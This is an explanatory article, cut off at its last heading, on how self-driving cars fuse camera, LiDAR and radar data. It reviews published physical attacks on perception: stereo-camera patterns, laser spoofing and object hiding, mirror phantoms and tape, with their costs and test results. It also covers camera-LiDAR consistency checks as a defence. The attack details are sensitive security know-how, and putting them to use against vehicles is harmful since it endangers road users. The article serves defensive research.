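# Sensor fusion and simulated red teaming as defences for self-driving cars against physical attacks

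## How does a self-driving car combine its sensors?

A self-driving car steers and brakes based on what its sensors measure. Most designs use cameras, radar, and LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Onboard software combines their data into a single model of the car's surroundings, a process called sensor fusion.

Someone outside a self-driving car can deceive its sensors by physical means, without touching the software. Researchers have done this with altered objects, projected light, mirrors and false laser returns. Two defences come up repeatedly. The first is to check camera and LiDAR data against each other, since a trick that fools a camera often does not affect LiDAR. The second is red teaming in simulation, which means searching a simulated world for conditions that make the driving system fail, so that engineers find the faults before they appear on the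 road. How much the cross-check can achieve depends a good deal on what each sensor measures and where the software combines their data.

### What each sensor measures

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), divides sensors into passive ones, which measure energy already present in the environment, and active ones, which emit energy and measure what comes back. A camera is passive. Its lens focuses ambient light onto a grid of pixels, producing an image with enough colour and texture to tell a red light from a green one or a child from a litter bin. A single image does not record distance, so software has to estimate it from indirect cues such as apparent size. TU Berlin's *Multi-Modal Fusion*, a chapter of an online textbook, notes that cameras also fail in fog, darkness and glare.

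LiDAR is active. It fires a short pulse of infrared light, waits for the echo and converts the delay into a distance:

d = ct/2

Here c is the speed of light and t the time between pulse and echo. Dividing by two accounts for the light travelling out and back. An echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds means the surface is 30 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. The sensor repeats the measurement in many directions to produce a set of 3D points called a point cloud. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes such clouds as sparse and irregular. Two beams 0.2 degrees apart land about 17 centimetres apart at a distance of 50 metres, so a distant pedestrian may return only a few points. The car also moves during a scan, so the software must correct every point for that motion. The cloud has no colour, rain degrades it,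 and a pulsed LiDAR does not measure speed directly.

The distance formula holds only if the detected pulse is the sensor's own, reflected straight back from the object. Light from another source also produces a point if it arrives at the right moment. This is one form of spoofing, which means feeding a sensor false signals from outside the vehicle.

Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's range and, from the Doppler shift of the returning wave, how fast the object is approaching or receding. Fog and rain affect radar much less than they affect the other two sensors. Its angular resolution is low, so it gives only a rough direction for an object and can merge two objects that are side by side into one.

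The sensors' strengths partly overlap, so manufacturers use them both to back each other up and to fill in what the others miss. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in American cities, relies on LiDAR and radar as a backup when conditions limit a camera's view. It also places short-range LiDARs so that the software can add accurate distances to camera images. Tesla is the well-known exception. Its system used only cameras when Fortune (2025) reported on it.

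### From measurement to braking

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on driving perception, describes a self-driving car's software as a pipeline. Perception turns raw data into a description of the scene, planning chooses a path through that scene, and control issues the steering, acceleration and braking commands.

In Autoware, an open-source driving system, detectors process each frame of sensor data and output objects, each with a position, a shape and a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", according to its *Perception component reference implementation design*. A tracker then links the detections across frames. It predicts the current position of each object it is already tracking, matches new detections to those predictions, updates the matched objects, discards stale ones and starts new tracks for unmatched detections. This gives each object an identity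 and a velocity. A prediction module estimates where the objects will go next, and the planner uses the result.

Tracking combines detections from successive frames, so an attack has to last for more than one frame to work. Gammelli and colleagues describe a common rule that confirms a new object only after M detections in the last N frames, and another that keeps tracking an object for a limited time after detections stop. If the first rule requires three detections in five frames, a false object that appears in only one frame is never confirmed, and a real object that vanishes for one frame is still tracked. A result on single images is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a result on a moving car with its tracker running.

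Later stages of the pipeline have less protection. Each module treats the previous module's output as correct, as Khan and colleagues stress, so an error in perception can reach the brakes uncorrected. Some systems add a late check. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories its driving model generates. Such a layer can reject a path that runs into a known object, but if it uses the same list of objects as the planner, it can't detect a collision with something missing from that list.

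### Matching a laser point to a pixel

To combine a camera with a LiDAR, the software has to know which pixel corresponds to which laser point. The geometry is that of a pinhole camera. Take a point that lies x metres to the right of the camera and z metres in front of it. It appears in the image at column

u = f·x/z + c

where f is the focal length expressed in pixels and c is now the column at the centre of the image (no longer the speed of light). The same formula, with height in place of x, gives the row.

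Let f be 1,000 pixels and c be 960. A point 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead appears in column 1,000 × 2/20 + 960 = 1,060. A point 4 metres to the right and 40 metres ahead appears in column 1,000 × 4/40 + 960, which is also 1,060. If the farther point is also twice as far above or below the camera's axis, both points lie on the same line of sight and fall on the same pixel. A car at 40 metres and a half-size picture of a car at 20 metres can therefore fill the same patch of an image. The LiDAR can easily tell the two points apart, because its echo takes about 134 nanoseconds to return from the nearer one and 268 from the farther.

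A laser point can be projected onto a specific camera pixel, but a pixel cannot be projected back to a specific point because it gives only a line of sight, not the distance along it.

Calibration supplies the numbers in the formula. The camera's own constants, such as f and c, are called intrinsic parameters. The extrinsic parameters describe the LiDAR's position and orientation relative to the camera, and the software uses them to rotate and shift each laser point into the camera's frame before it applies the formula. If the assumed heading of one sensor is wrong by one degree, points near the centre of the image move by about 17 pixels, and an object 100 metres away shifts sideways by about 1.7 metres, roughly half a lane. Timing errors also displace objects. A measurement might arrive 30 milliseconds late, and in that time an oncoming car at 30 metres per second travels 90 centimetres.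 Gammelli and colleagues add that calibration is never finished, because temperature, wear and firmware updates all shift a sensor's parameters. Any comparison between camera and LiDAR must therefore tolerate small mismatches, and an attack that stays within that tolerance could go unnoticed.

### Early, feature-level and late fusion

Designs differ in how much processing each sensor's data goes through before it meets the others.

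Early fusion combines raw or nearly raw data. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion methods, gives PointPainting as an example. A neural network first labels every pixel of the camera image with scores for classes such as "car" or "road". The software then projects each laser point into the image and attaches the scores from the matching pixel to that point. A LiDAR detector processes the resulting "painted" point cloud. The boundaries between fusion types are loose. The class scores are already a network's output, and *TriLICT* (2026), a paper on camera-LiDAR segmentation, classifies PointPainting as feature-level fusion instead.

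In feature-level fusion, a separate neural network for each sensor turns its data into features, which are arrays of numbers that encode patterns useful for recognition, and the system then merges these features. BEVFusion, the standard example, places camera and LiDAR features on a shared map of the ground seen from above (BEV stands for bird's-eye view). LiDAR points have 3D positions, which determine where they go on the map. Camera features lack these positions, as the pixel example showed, so designs of this type have to estimate their depth or learn which image regions correspond to which patches of ground. Another network then detects objects from the merged map.

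In late fusion, each sensor's software detects objects separately, and the system then combines the detections. In the version Khan and colleagues describe, the system projects the LiDAR's 3D box into the camera image, then divides the area it shares with the camera's box by the total area the two boxes cover together. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the system treats the two boxes as one object. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* goes further by having its camera channel and its radar-LiDAR channel each build a complete model of the surroundings.

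Early fusion keeps the most information but is the most sensitive to calibration. Late fusion is modular and tolerates the partial failure of a sensor, according to another survey, *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), but it depends heavily on the individual detectors and cannot use faint evidence that matters only when combined. Feature-level fusion falls between the two and tends to be accurate. Its drawback for security is that a trained network resolves conflicts between the sensors internally, so there may be no step at which an engineer can see that the camera and the LiDAR disagreed.

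*TriLICT* notes that feature-level fusion has become the dominant approach in research on combining cameras and LiDAR, and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds the same preference among recent camera-radar models. Companies disclose only part of what they use on the road. Waymo describes a "sensor fusion encoder" that merges camera, LiDAR and radar data over time and produces both objects and learned features. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report from a chip conference, says that features from all three sensors enter that encoder. This looks like feature-level fusion, although Waymo does not use the term. Mobileye uses late fusion instead.

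Autoware mixes fusion methods. Version 2.0.0 detects objects with LiDAR alone by default and offers PointPainting and BEVFusion as options. Its tracker accepts up to twelve streams of finished detections, which is late fusion. For each stream, a settings file specifies whether detections can start a new track and whether the tracker should rely on their size, class or orientation. Autoware's developers advise against using camera-LiDAR detectors where camera data often drops out. Their BEVFusion software keeps using the last image from each camera, even when it is old.

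### The assumption of one correct sensor

The case for fusion as a defence rests on the assumption that, at any moment, at least one sensor still supplies the correct result. For example, stickers on a sign change its colours but not its shape, so they barely affect a LiDAR. If an attacker cannot corrupt every sensor at once, some fusion method could in principle use an unaffected one to detect or prevent the attack. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) states this assumption explicitly before challenging it.

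"Could" carries much of the weight in that argument. A correct sensor helps only if the system gives it enough influence, and ordinary fusion distributes influence by precision. Gammelli and colleagues derive the textbook rule for two noisy measurements z₁ and z₂ of the same quantity, with variances σ₁² and σ₂²:

estimate = (z₁σ₂² + z₂σ₁²) / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose the LiDAR measures the distance to the car ahead as 20 metres, with a typical error of 0.1 metres, and the camera software estimates it as 22 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres. The rule gives 20.005 metres, which is sensible because the LiDAR is far more precise. If an attacker shifts the LiDAR reading to 10 metres, the estimate drops to 10.03 metres, because the camera, though still correct to within its typical error, has only about a four-hundredth of the weight. The calculated uncertainty stays just under 0.1 metres, as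 before.

A separate consistency check, which tests whether two sensors' readings of the same scene are compatible, would flag a gap of 12 metres. It would not show which reading is correct, and two sensors cannot provide a majority. Late fusion has the same problem, because engineers must choose a rule for handling conflicts. If the car accepts any object that either sensor detects, a successful attack on one sensor is enough to create a false obstacle. If it requires both sensors to detect the object, a successful attack on one is enough to hide a real obstacle. Engineers can write subtler priority rules, but every rule must still favour one result when the sensors conflict. Cao and colleagues found hard-coded matching and priority rules in the Apollo and Autoware.AI systems of the time.

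The assumption also requires the sensors to measure the same thing. Camera and LiDAR can both detect a solid object in the lane, but only the camera can read the colour of a traffic light, so LiDAR can't be used to check that reading.

### Accidental faults and deliberate attacks

Engineers developed sensor fusion mainly to cope with accidental problems such as noise, dirt, rain or a dead sensor, which statistical methods handle well. In Gammelli and colleagues' scheme, the system compares each measurement with what it predicted, rejects those that are too far off, and gives less weight to a sensor that keeps failing this test. In a rainstorm, the camera loses influence while the radar keeps working, and the camera regains its influence when the rain stops.

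Unlike rain, an attacker can choose when to interfere, target the sensor with the most weight, and keep each false reading close enough to the prediction to be accepted. Sensor failures also can't be assumed to be independent during an attack. Mobileye argues that separate channels need only tens of thousands of hours of validation data each, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses early. Such a claim rests on multiplying the channels' failure rates. If each of two channels fails in one hour out of 10,000, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. This is a fair approximation for accidental failures if the channels share no common weakness, but it doesn't apply when an attacker tries to make both fail together.

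Two kinds of attack recur in the research. A phantom attack makes the car perceive an object that is not there, which would probably cause needless braking or swerving. A hiding attack makes the car miss a real object, which would probably cause a collision. Studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the target model's internals, such as its structure and trained weights. A black-box attacker works without that knowledge, either from the system's visible behaviour or by preparing the attack on a different model in the hope that it carries over. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, black-box attacks are concentrated on cameras, while most work on LiDAR and radar assumes a white-box attacker. White-box results are best read as a test of what is possible in the worst case. White-box access can be realistic, since some driving software is open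 source and, as Cao and colleagues point out, an attacker can buy or rent a car and reverse-engineer it.

Rain or an attack may leave a car with too little usable data to keep driving. A car that cannot safely continue its trip enters a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Stopping still carries some risk, because a car that brakes hard in a moving lane can be hit from behind. Mobileye presents its two channels partly as a way to delay the stop, with one channel able to keep the car driving safely after the other fails. This works if the car can identify the failed channel, which is easy when a camera stops working but harder when an attacker feeds it false input, because its images may still be sharp and plausible.

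## What can an attacker do to a single sensor?

An attacker can fool a camera by changing the pattern of light that reaches it, and can fool a LiDAR by sending it extra light or redirecting its pulses. The attacks differ in how close the attacker has to get, how much knowledge of the sensor they require, and whether anyone has made them work on a moving car.

### Printed patterns and projected light

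The simplest attacks on cameras use printed patterns. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey mainly about LiDAR, notes that stickers and patches can make camera software miss an object or misclassify it. These patterns exploit what a neural network has learned, so attackers usually design them using a copy of the target model or a similar one. Attackers can also distort distance estimates made from a single image. *π-Jack*, an earlier paper, describes an attack that manipulates the perspective cues single-camera software relies on. It raised the software's average depth error by more than 14 metres without access to the model's internals, and caused braking and collisions in simulation.

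An attacker can also project light, which needs no contact with the object and leaves nothing behind. A laser aimed at a camera creates misleading patterns in its images, but Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blinded by the Beam* that earlier versions of the attack were hard to use in real time because they needed constant adjustment.

Some vehicles and robots estimate depth with a stereo camera, meaning two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in noticeably different places in the two images, and a distant one hardly moves. The software finds the same feature in both images, measures the shift s in pixels, and calculates

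distance = f·b/s

where f is again the focal length in pixels and b is the gap between the cameras. With f at 1,000 pixels and the cameras 20 centimetres apart, a shift of 10 pixels means 20 metres. All of this depends on matching the right features. *DoubleStar* (2021) broke the matching with two bright lights, one stronger in the left camera and the other stronger in the right. The software took them for one object and reported an obstacle close by.

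Stripes create the same problem without glare. If they repeat every 5 pixels, shifts of 5, 10 and 15 pixels line up about equally well, and these correspond to distances of 40, 20 and 13.3 metres. For an object 20 metres away, an error of one stripe can make it seem 20 metres farther or 6.7 metres closer.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that uses this kind of ambiguity to control how far away real obstacles appear. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, simple repeating patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The attacker needs only a suitable pattern in the camera's view, with no machine learning. The paper traces the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and correct for calibration. The team also tested a second commercial camera, two conventional matching algorithms, three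 neural networks and a model that adds LiDAR data.

In the driving test described in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The software underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. At ten frames per second, that is five frames, so a tracker that requires three detections in five would not have filtered it out. The team also ran the attack at up to 40 km/h, but only in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

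Making an obstacle appear farther away is probably more dangerous than making it appear closer, because the car would brake late. However, the 20-metre figure comes from tests of the camera, and the team reports needless braking from the real driving test. Existing defences did not work. The team's defence uses the similarity scores from the matching step to recognise ambiguous patterns and suppress the wrong depth.

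A patch can also disappear from stereo depth altogether. *DepthVanish* (2025) achieved this in digital and physical tests by optimising the gaps in its patches. It suggests countermeasures that include combining stereo with other sources of depth, such as LiDAR.

### Tape on the sensor

Researchers from Munich presented a "perspective-shift attack" at VehicleSec, a vehicle security conference, in August 2026. It works on either a camera or a LiDAR. The attacker has to stick a particular tape over the sensor, so they must be able to touch the car (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*). Laskov gives no figures for the resulting error and does not mention a test on a moving vehicle.

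Having to touch the sensor does limit attackers, though perhaps less than it seems to. Both kinds of sensor are on the outside of the car, and Laskov asks readers when they last checked theirs for tape. A fleet operator that inspects its cars between shifts, however, has a fair chance of finding it.

### False laser returns

To put a false point at a chosen distance, an attacker has to time the laser pulse precisely. Older LiDARs fire on a fixed schedule, so an attacker who detects a few of their pulses can predict the rest.

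Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (published at the security conference NDSS in 2024), tested spoofing on nine LiDARs at distances of up to 10 metres. Nearly all earlier research had used one sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. On that sensor, the team injected more than 6,000 false points, compared with about 200 in most earlier injection attacks, and arranged them into the shapes of cars, people and text. About 2,000 points are enough to resemble a car close ahead. But the VLP-16 was the only sensor on which they could draw a chosen shape. The slightly newer VLP-32c, for example, fires two pulses at a time, so false points appeared in pairs at equal distances.

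Two features of newer LiDARs hindered attacks. Manufacturers added both to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with one another, not for security.

*Timing randomisation* varies the interval between pulses, so the attacker can't predict when the next one will come. False points still appear, but at scattered distances. The typical scatter was 1.5 metres on the RoboSense Helios and 26 metres on the Livox Horizon. To test the effect on detection, the team inserted a false car with these errors into a recorded road scene. Five detectors trained on the same dataset accepted the false car in 80 to 100% of cases without randomisation, and in 16 to 34% on average with it.

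The benefit depended heavily on the detector's training data. PointPillars, a common LiDAR detector, accepted the scattered car 10% of the time when trained on data from Apollo, Baidu's driving system, and every time when trained on nuScenes, a public dataset. A better LiDAR may achieve little if its detection software is this prone to false positives.

*Pulse fingerprinting* sends pulses in pairs and accepts an echo only if its two pulses have the same gap between them. On the Hesai XT32 it let through just 113 false points. But detectors can recognise a car from very few points, and in the team's model this level of fingerprinting lowered the success of false objects by only 3% on average.

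### Hiding real objects from LiDAR

Hiding an object takes less precision than faking one, because the attacker only has to make the measured distances wrong. Sato and colleagues fired pulses faster than the LiDAR takes measurements, so a false pulse arrived during every measurement and overpowered the weaker real echo. The attacker therefore does not need to know when the LiDAR fires. The object's points jumped to random distances or vanished. In an outdoor demonstration, five real cars disappeared from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

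Randomised timing reduced the success of this attack by 35% on average, and fingerprinting reduced it by 63%. The team had no laser to match the unusual wavelength of the Ouster OS1-32, which is why that sensor lost only 28 points and appeared the most resistant. An attacker with the right laser might do much better.

These attacks all took place within 10 metres of a stationary LiDAR. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at NDSS in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested the attack on a private test road. Their roadside device aimed itself at an approaching car from up to 110 metres away, while a pedestrian stood two metres beside the lane. The attack did not weaken as the car's speed increased. At 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian from a car with a Livox Horizon LiDAR in at least 96% of cases until the car was 20 metres away. A car at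 that speed needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time.

The team also developed a version of the attack for LiDARs with fingerprinting. It concentrates its pulses on the moments when the LiDAR scans the target, so the attacker needs to know roughly when those scans happen, which they can learn by observing the sensor. With everything stationary, the attack removed at least 96% of the points in the targeted area on two Hesai models, the XT32 and the AT128.

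The results on the road were less clear than the headline figures. At 60 km/h, the AT128 system always detected a pedestrian more than 50 metres away without the attack and never did with it. Between 30 and 40 metres, it missed the pedestrian 47% of the time without the attack and 87% with it. Between 20 and 30 metres, the rates were 51% and 50%, so the attack made no measurable difference at the range where braking becomes urgent. The researchers attribute the drop in the attack's effect to their device sometimes failing to pick up the LiDAR's light, and expect better equipment to fix this.

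Finally, they attacked a small vehicle that Autoware was driving. Without the attack, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it hit the car. In a separate test, it stopped for a wall that did not exist. These runs are the best evidence that spoofing can affect how a complete driving system behaves, but the vehicle was moving at only 5 km/h in the collision and 15 km/h in the false wall test. It also used a 2017 LiDAR, the VLP-32c, and detected obstacles from LiDAR data alone. The study did not test an attack on a fast car with a modern LiDAR while software was driving it.

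Sato and colleagues conclude that self-driving cars must use newer LiDARs, and they urge manufacturers to strengthen both protective features. However, manufacturers can strengthen fingerprinting only to a point. Adding pulses to each measurement increases the total laser power, which could harm people's eyes. If the total power stays fixed, the extra pulses reduce the sensor's range.

Protecting pulse timing also leaves other attacks possible. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) altered a LiDAR's output with electromagnetic interference instead of a laser. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false returns to mislead a moving robot about its own position. A system that checks only for false or missing objects could overlook such an error.

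### Mirrors

A mirror redirects the LiDAR's own pulses. The returning echo comes from a pulse the sensor fired and has the right wavelength and fingerprint, so the protections described above provide no basis for rejecting it. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) examined what an attacker could do with ordinary flat mirrors costing about $60 in total.

Suppose a LiDAR pulse travels a metres to a mirror, bounces off and travels another b metres to a wall, then returns the same way. Its full path is 2(a + b), so the LiDAR calculates a distance of a + b. This calculation assumes the pulse travelled in a straight line. If the mirror is 5 metres away and the wall is 3 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR reports a phantom point 8 metres away in the mirror's direction, where there may be only empty road.

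The same effect can hide an object. A mirror in front of an obstacle diverts the pulses that would have hit it, leaving a gap in the scan if they never return. It is worse if the pulses land on the road, because the scan then shows what looks like ordinary ground, and software that looks for gaps will not find one.

The team tested both attacks in a closed car park with an Ouster OS1-128 on a car's roof. A traffic cone stood 4 metres in front of the stationary car, and placing a mirror between them made the cone vanish from the point cloud at every angle they tried. For the phantom tests, a driver approached the mirrors at 8 km/h. False points appeared behind the mirrors in every trial, and larger mirrors produced denser clusters.

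They then looked at how Autoware interpreted the data. With the smallest mirror area, it reported an "unknown" object, which the planner still treated as an obstacle. With larger areas, it reported a car, at 65% and then 74% confidence. When Autoware was driving, also at 8 km/h, the car stopped for the phantom in every successful attack. The mirror's tilt determined whether the car stopped early (before a turn) or abruptly (in the middle of one).

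The evidence for hiding objects is weaker. Autoware's map marked the cone's position as free space, but the tests with Autoware in control covered only phantoms, so no car drove into a hidden obstacle. The attack also requires a mirror in front of the obstacle, and a camera may well detect the mirror.

To study faster driving, Yahia and colleagues fitted equations to their outdoor measurements. The equations use the mirror's distance, tilt and area to predict how many false points there will be, where they will be, and how likely they are to appear. The team used them to add false points to LiDAR scans in CARLA as a simulated car approached a junction. The car braked from just over 25 km/h to a stop in about a second, and the car behind hit it. The same happened in all three mirror arrangements they list, including one with only about 25 false points.

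I would not rely too heavily on this part. The crash itself depends on the simple rule that controlled the following car, and one of the equations is odd. It makes the phantom's sideways position proportional to tan(2θ), where θ is the mirror's tilt. That expression is undefined at 45 degrees, one of the angles tested, so the equation as printed can't have produced the close fit reported for that angle.

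The paper proposes three defences, but the team tried only one, a thermal camera. It showed the mirror as a cool rectangle on warm asphalt, and nothing unusual where the LiDAR reported a phantom car. However, thermal cameras have low resolution, and hot weather reduces the contrast. A real object at the same temperature as the road might also be hard to tell from a phantom. The other two proposals are a monitor that would flag conflicts between LiDAR and other sensors, and a neural network that would recognise mirror reflections from the strength and shape of each returning pulse.

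In a related attack, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (*Invisible but Detected*) used reflective material to create a false shadow, a gap in the LiDAR data that a detector mistook for an object at distances from 1 to 14 metres. They report that their own defence stopped the attack every time.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

The table lists what each of the main attacks requires and the most realistic test behind it.

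| Attack | What the attacker needs | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern against stereo cameras (Bhupathiraju and colleagues) | A pattern or projector in the camera's view | Driving test at a controlled site; 40 km/h in simulation |
| Tape on a camera or LiDAR (Laskov) | Physical contact and a particular tape | Not given |
| False laser returns (Sato and colleagues) | A roadside laser and a LiDAR with predictable timing | 15 km/h with Autoware driving |
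| Hiding objects by laser (Sato and colleagues) | A self-aiming roadside laser; rough scan timing if the LiDAR uses fingerprinting | 60 km/h, detection only; 5 km/h with Autoware driving |
| Phantom by mirror (Yahia and colleagues) | Mirrors beside a route the car will take | 8 km/h with Autoware driving |
| Hiding objects by mirror (Yahia and colleagues) | A mirror in front of the obstacle | Stationary car |

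None of these studies documents a malicious attack on a public road. Cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the mirrors are cheap and the self-aiming laser used about $2,300 of parts plus roughly $11,000 of general-purpose equipment, much of which cheaper devices could replace. Perhaps few people have a motive, though Sato and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want to damage the reputation of self-driving services. They warned companies that use LiDAR before publishing, and they add that robotaxi operators may have their own countermeasures that outsiders don't know about.

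An attack may also have happened without anyone recognising it. A car that brakes for a phantom looks much like a car with a software fault, and a projector or laser leaves no trace once it is off. Some of the same errors occur without an attacker. Stripes on a fence can confuse a stereo camera, and glass or a wet road can reflect LiDAR pulses like a mirror.

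## How does checking the camera against the LiDAR work, and what can it prove?

Most of the attacks described so far change what one sensor measures without affecting the other. A roadside laser can add a car-shaped cluster of points to the LiDAR point cloud, but the camera image still shows an empty road. A consistency check looks for mismatches like this. The simplest kind compares the objects that each detector outputs, as in late fusion, so engineers can add it to existing camera and LiDAR detectors without retraining either one.

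### Matching two sets of detections

The software first has to pair camera and LiDAR data from the same moment, which takes care because a spinning LiDAR does not measure everything at once. The Autoware Foundation's documentation page *autoware_image_projection_based_fusion* describes a LiDAR that takes 100 milliseconds per turn and six cameras that each fire when the beam passes the area they face. The images are timestamped between 10 and 93 milliseconds after the LiDAR data. The software subtracts these known offsets, then matches images and LiDAR data whose times agree. Its simpler mode allows a gap of up to 50 milliseconds by default, during which a car closing at 30 metres per second moves 1.5 metres. A stricter mode allows only a few milliseconds.

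If the LiDAR data arrive without any camera detections, Autoware waits 50 milliseconds by default, then publishes its result anyway and logs an error. So if the camera fails or its data arrive too late, the comparison stops but the planner still receives objects. Anyone relying on the comparison for security would need the rest of the system to react to that error.

Next, the software projects the eight corners of each LiDAR box into the image and draws a rectangle around them. It then compares this rectangle with each camera box by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. This is the overlap ratio from late fusion, known as intersection over union (IoU).

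Two boxes of 100 by 80 pixels, one shifted sideways by 20 pixels, share 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels and together cover 8,000 + 8,000 − 6,400 = 9,600, so their IoU is 6,400 / 9,600 ≈ 0.67. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't touch score 0. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (Deniz and Koçyiğit, 2026) uses a lenient threshold of 0.25.

Overlap alone is a weak test because an error in distance barely shows in an image. Suppose a real car is 40 metres straight ahead and an attacker makes the LiDAR place it at 20 metres. If we treat the back of the car as a flat rectangle, the projected LiDAR box is twice as wide and twice as tall as the camera's box and contains it, so the IoU is 1/4, just enough to pass. Any false distance between 20 and 80 metres would also pass. This tolerance is a vulnerability in a security check, though Deniz and Koçyiğit use it to pair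 boxes that belong to the same object but lie metres apart along the line of sight.

To close it, the software has to compare distances as well. A camera can estimate distance from apparent height:

distance = f·H/h

where f is again the focal length in pixels, H is the object's real height and h its height in the image. With f at 1,000, a car 1.73 metres tall that fills 43 pixels is about 40 metres away, which contradicts a LiDAR reading of 20. The estimate is only as good as the assumed height, though. If the real car is 10% taller than assumed, the estimate is off by about 4 metres at that range, so the tolerance has to grow with distance.

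The system can also check whether the camera's class label fits the size of the LiDAR box. A camera detection labelled "pedestrian" should not match a box 4 metres long, and Deniz and Koçyiğit point out that a 12-metre box can't be a car.

Camera detections also have to be checked against the LiDAR, or the comparison would never catch a false object in the image. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, although its purpose is to find each object's distance. The software deletes the LiDAR points that belong to the ground, projects the rest into the image and keeps those that fall inside the camera's box. A picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road would leave no points, because the road's points have been deleted, but a pedestrian on a billboard would probably leave many, because the billboard is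 solid. Such pictures can cause false detections even without an attacker. An early version of Deniz and Koçyiğit's system, which finds objects from text prompts, detected people in advertisements until they changed the prompt from "person" to "pedestrian".

Deniz and Koçyiğit use camera detections to adjust the confidence scores of LiDAR detections, which they sort into three groups. A detection is confirmed if a camera detection of the same class overlaps it, contradicted if only other classes overlap it, and unwitnessed if nothing does. Confirmed detections keep their score, while contradicted ones have theirs multiplied by 0.85 and unwitnessed ones by 0.6. This raised the accuracy of a LiDAR-only detector from 0.596 to 0.630 (mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1), about half the gain from a detector trained on both sensors. They did not test the method against attacks.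 Lowering a score is also a mild response, since an unwitnessed phantom that starts at 0.9 still scores 0.54, and whether the car brakes for it depends on the planner's threshold.

### Either sensor or both?

A stricter system has to decide whether an object that only one sensor reports is real. It can accept an object when either sensor reports it, or only when both do. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real objects and reports a false one 0.1% of the time, and that their errors are independent.

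| Rule | Real objects missed | False objects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 0.1% |
| Either sensor | 0.01% | about 0.2% |
| Both sensors | about 2% | 0.0001% |

With "either", the car misses an object only if both sensors miss it, which happens in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, but it responds to every false alarm from either sensor. With "both", it has fewer false alarms but misses more objects. A missed pedestrian is usually worse than a needless stop, which favours "either" for braking, though a car that keeps stopping for nothing is also dangerous.

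Suppose an attacker can make the LiDAR miss an object 90% of the time. Under "either", the car misses the object only 0.9% of the time, because the camera still detects it in nearly all cases. Under "both", the car misses it about 90% of the time. If the attacker instead makes the LiDAR detect a phantom object 90% of the time, the car accepts the phantom 90% of the time under "either" and only 0.09% of the time under "both".

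The better figure in each pair depends on the camera's errors being unrelated to the LiDAR's. If each sensor misses a share p of objects, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p at 1%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the chance of a joint miss from 0.01% to 0.11%. Some correlation arises without an attacker, because a distant, half-hidden pedestrian gives the camera few pixels and the LiDAR few points. An attacker can add much more, as Cao and colleagues did by altering an object's shape, which changes the image and the point cloud together. Such an object raises both p and ρ, so the 0.01% figure no longer applies.

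Real systems mix the two rules. In the Autoware module described in *roi_detected_object_fusion*, a LiDAR detection passes without a camera check if its probability of being real exceeds a set threshold, and distant detections can pass too. The rest must overlap a camera detection. This is a reasonable way to improve accuracy, because cameras are weak at long range and a confident LiDAR detection is usually right. But it is a poor defence against spoofing, because a dense, convincing phantom would skip the check while a faint one would face it. A related module in the Autoware Foundation's *roi_cluster_fusion* uses overlap to filter out clusters of LiDAR points that are unlikely to be objects. Engineers built both modules to improve detection and labelling, not for security, so having them does not mean a car will warn of spoofing.

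### Why a disagreement doesn't identify the faulty sensor

If the LiDAR reports a car 15 metres ahead and the camera reports an empty lane, someone may be spoofing the LiDAR, or the camera software may have missed a dark car. Both situations produce the same pair of detections, so no rule that uses only that pair can tell them apart. If the sensors were observing the same place at the same time, the disagreement proves that at least one result is wrong, but deciding which to believe requires other information.

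Agreement proves less than one might hope, too, because two matching detections may both be wrong.

Past reliability helps a little in deciding which sensor to trust. At night an engineer might reasonably trust the LiDAR more, but an attacker can also choose to work at night. A better solution is to have some sensors that the attacker can't reach. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) uses these secure sensors and a model of how the system moves to calculate every state the system could be in, and from that every reading an unattacked sensor could give. A reading outside this range identifies its sensor as attacked. The proof requires some sensors to be secure, and neither a camera nor a LiDAR is secure on a public road. A car's internal motion sensor is much harder to spoof, but it can't detect obstacles.

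### Interval fusion with three or more sensors

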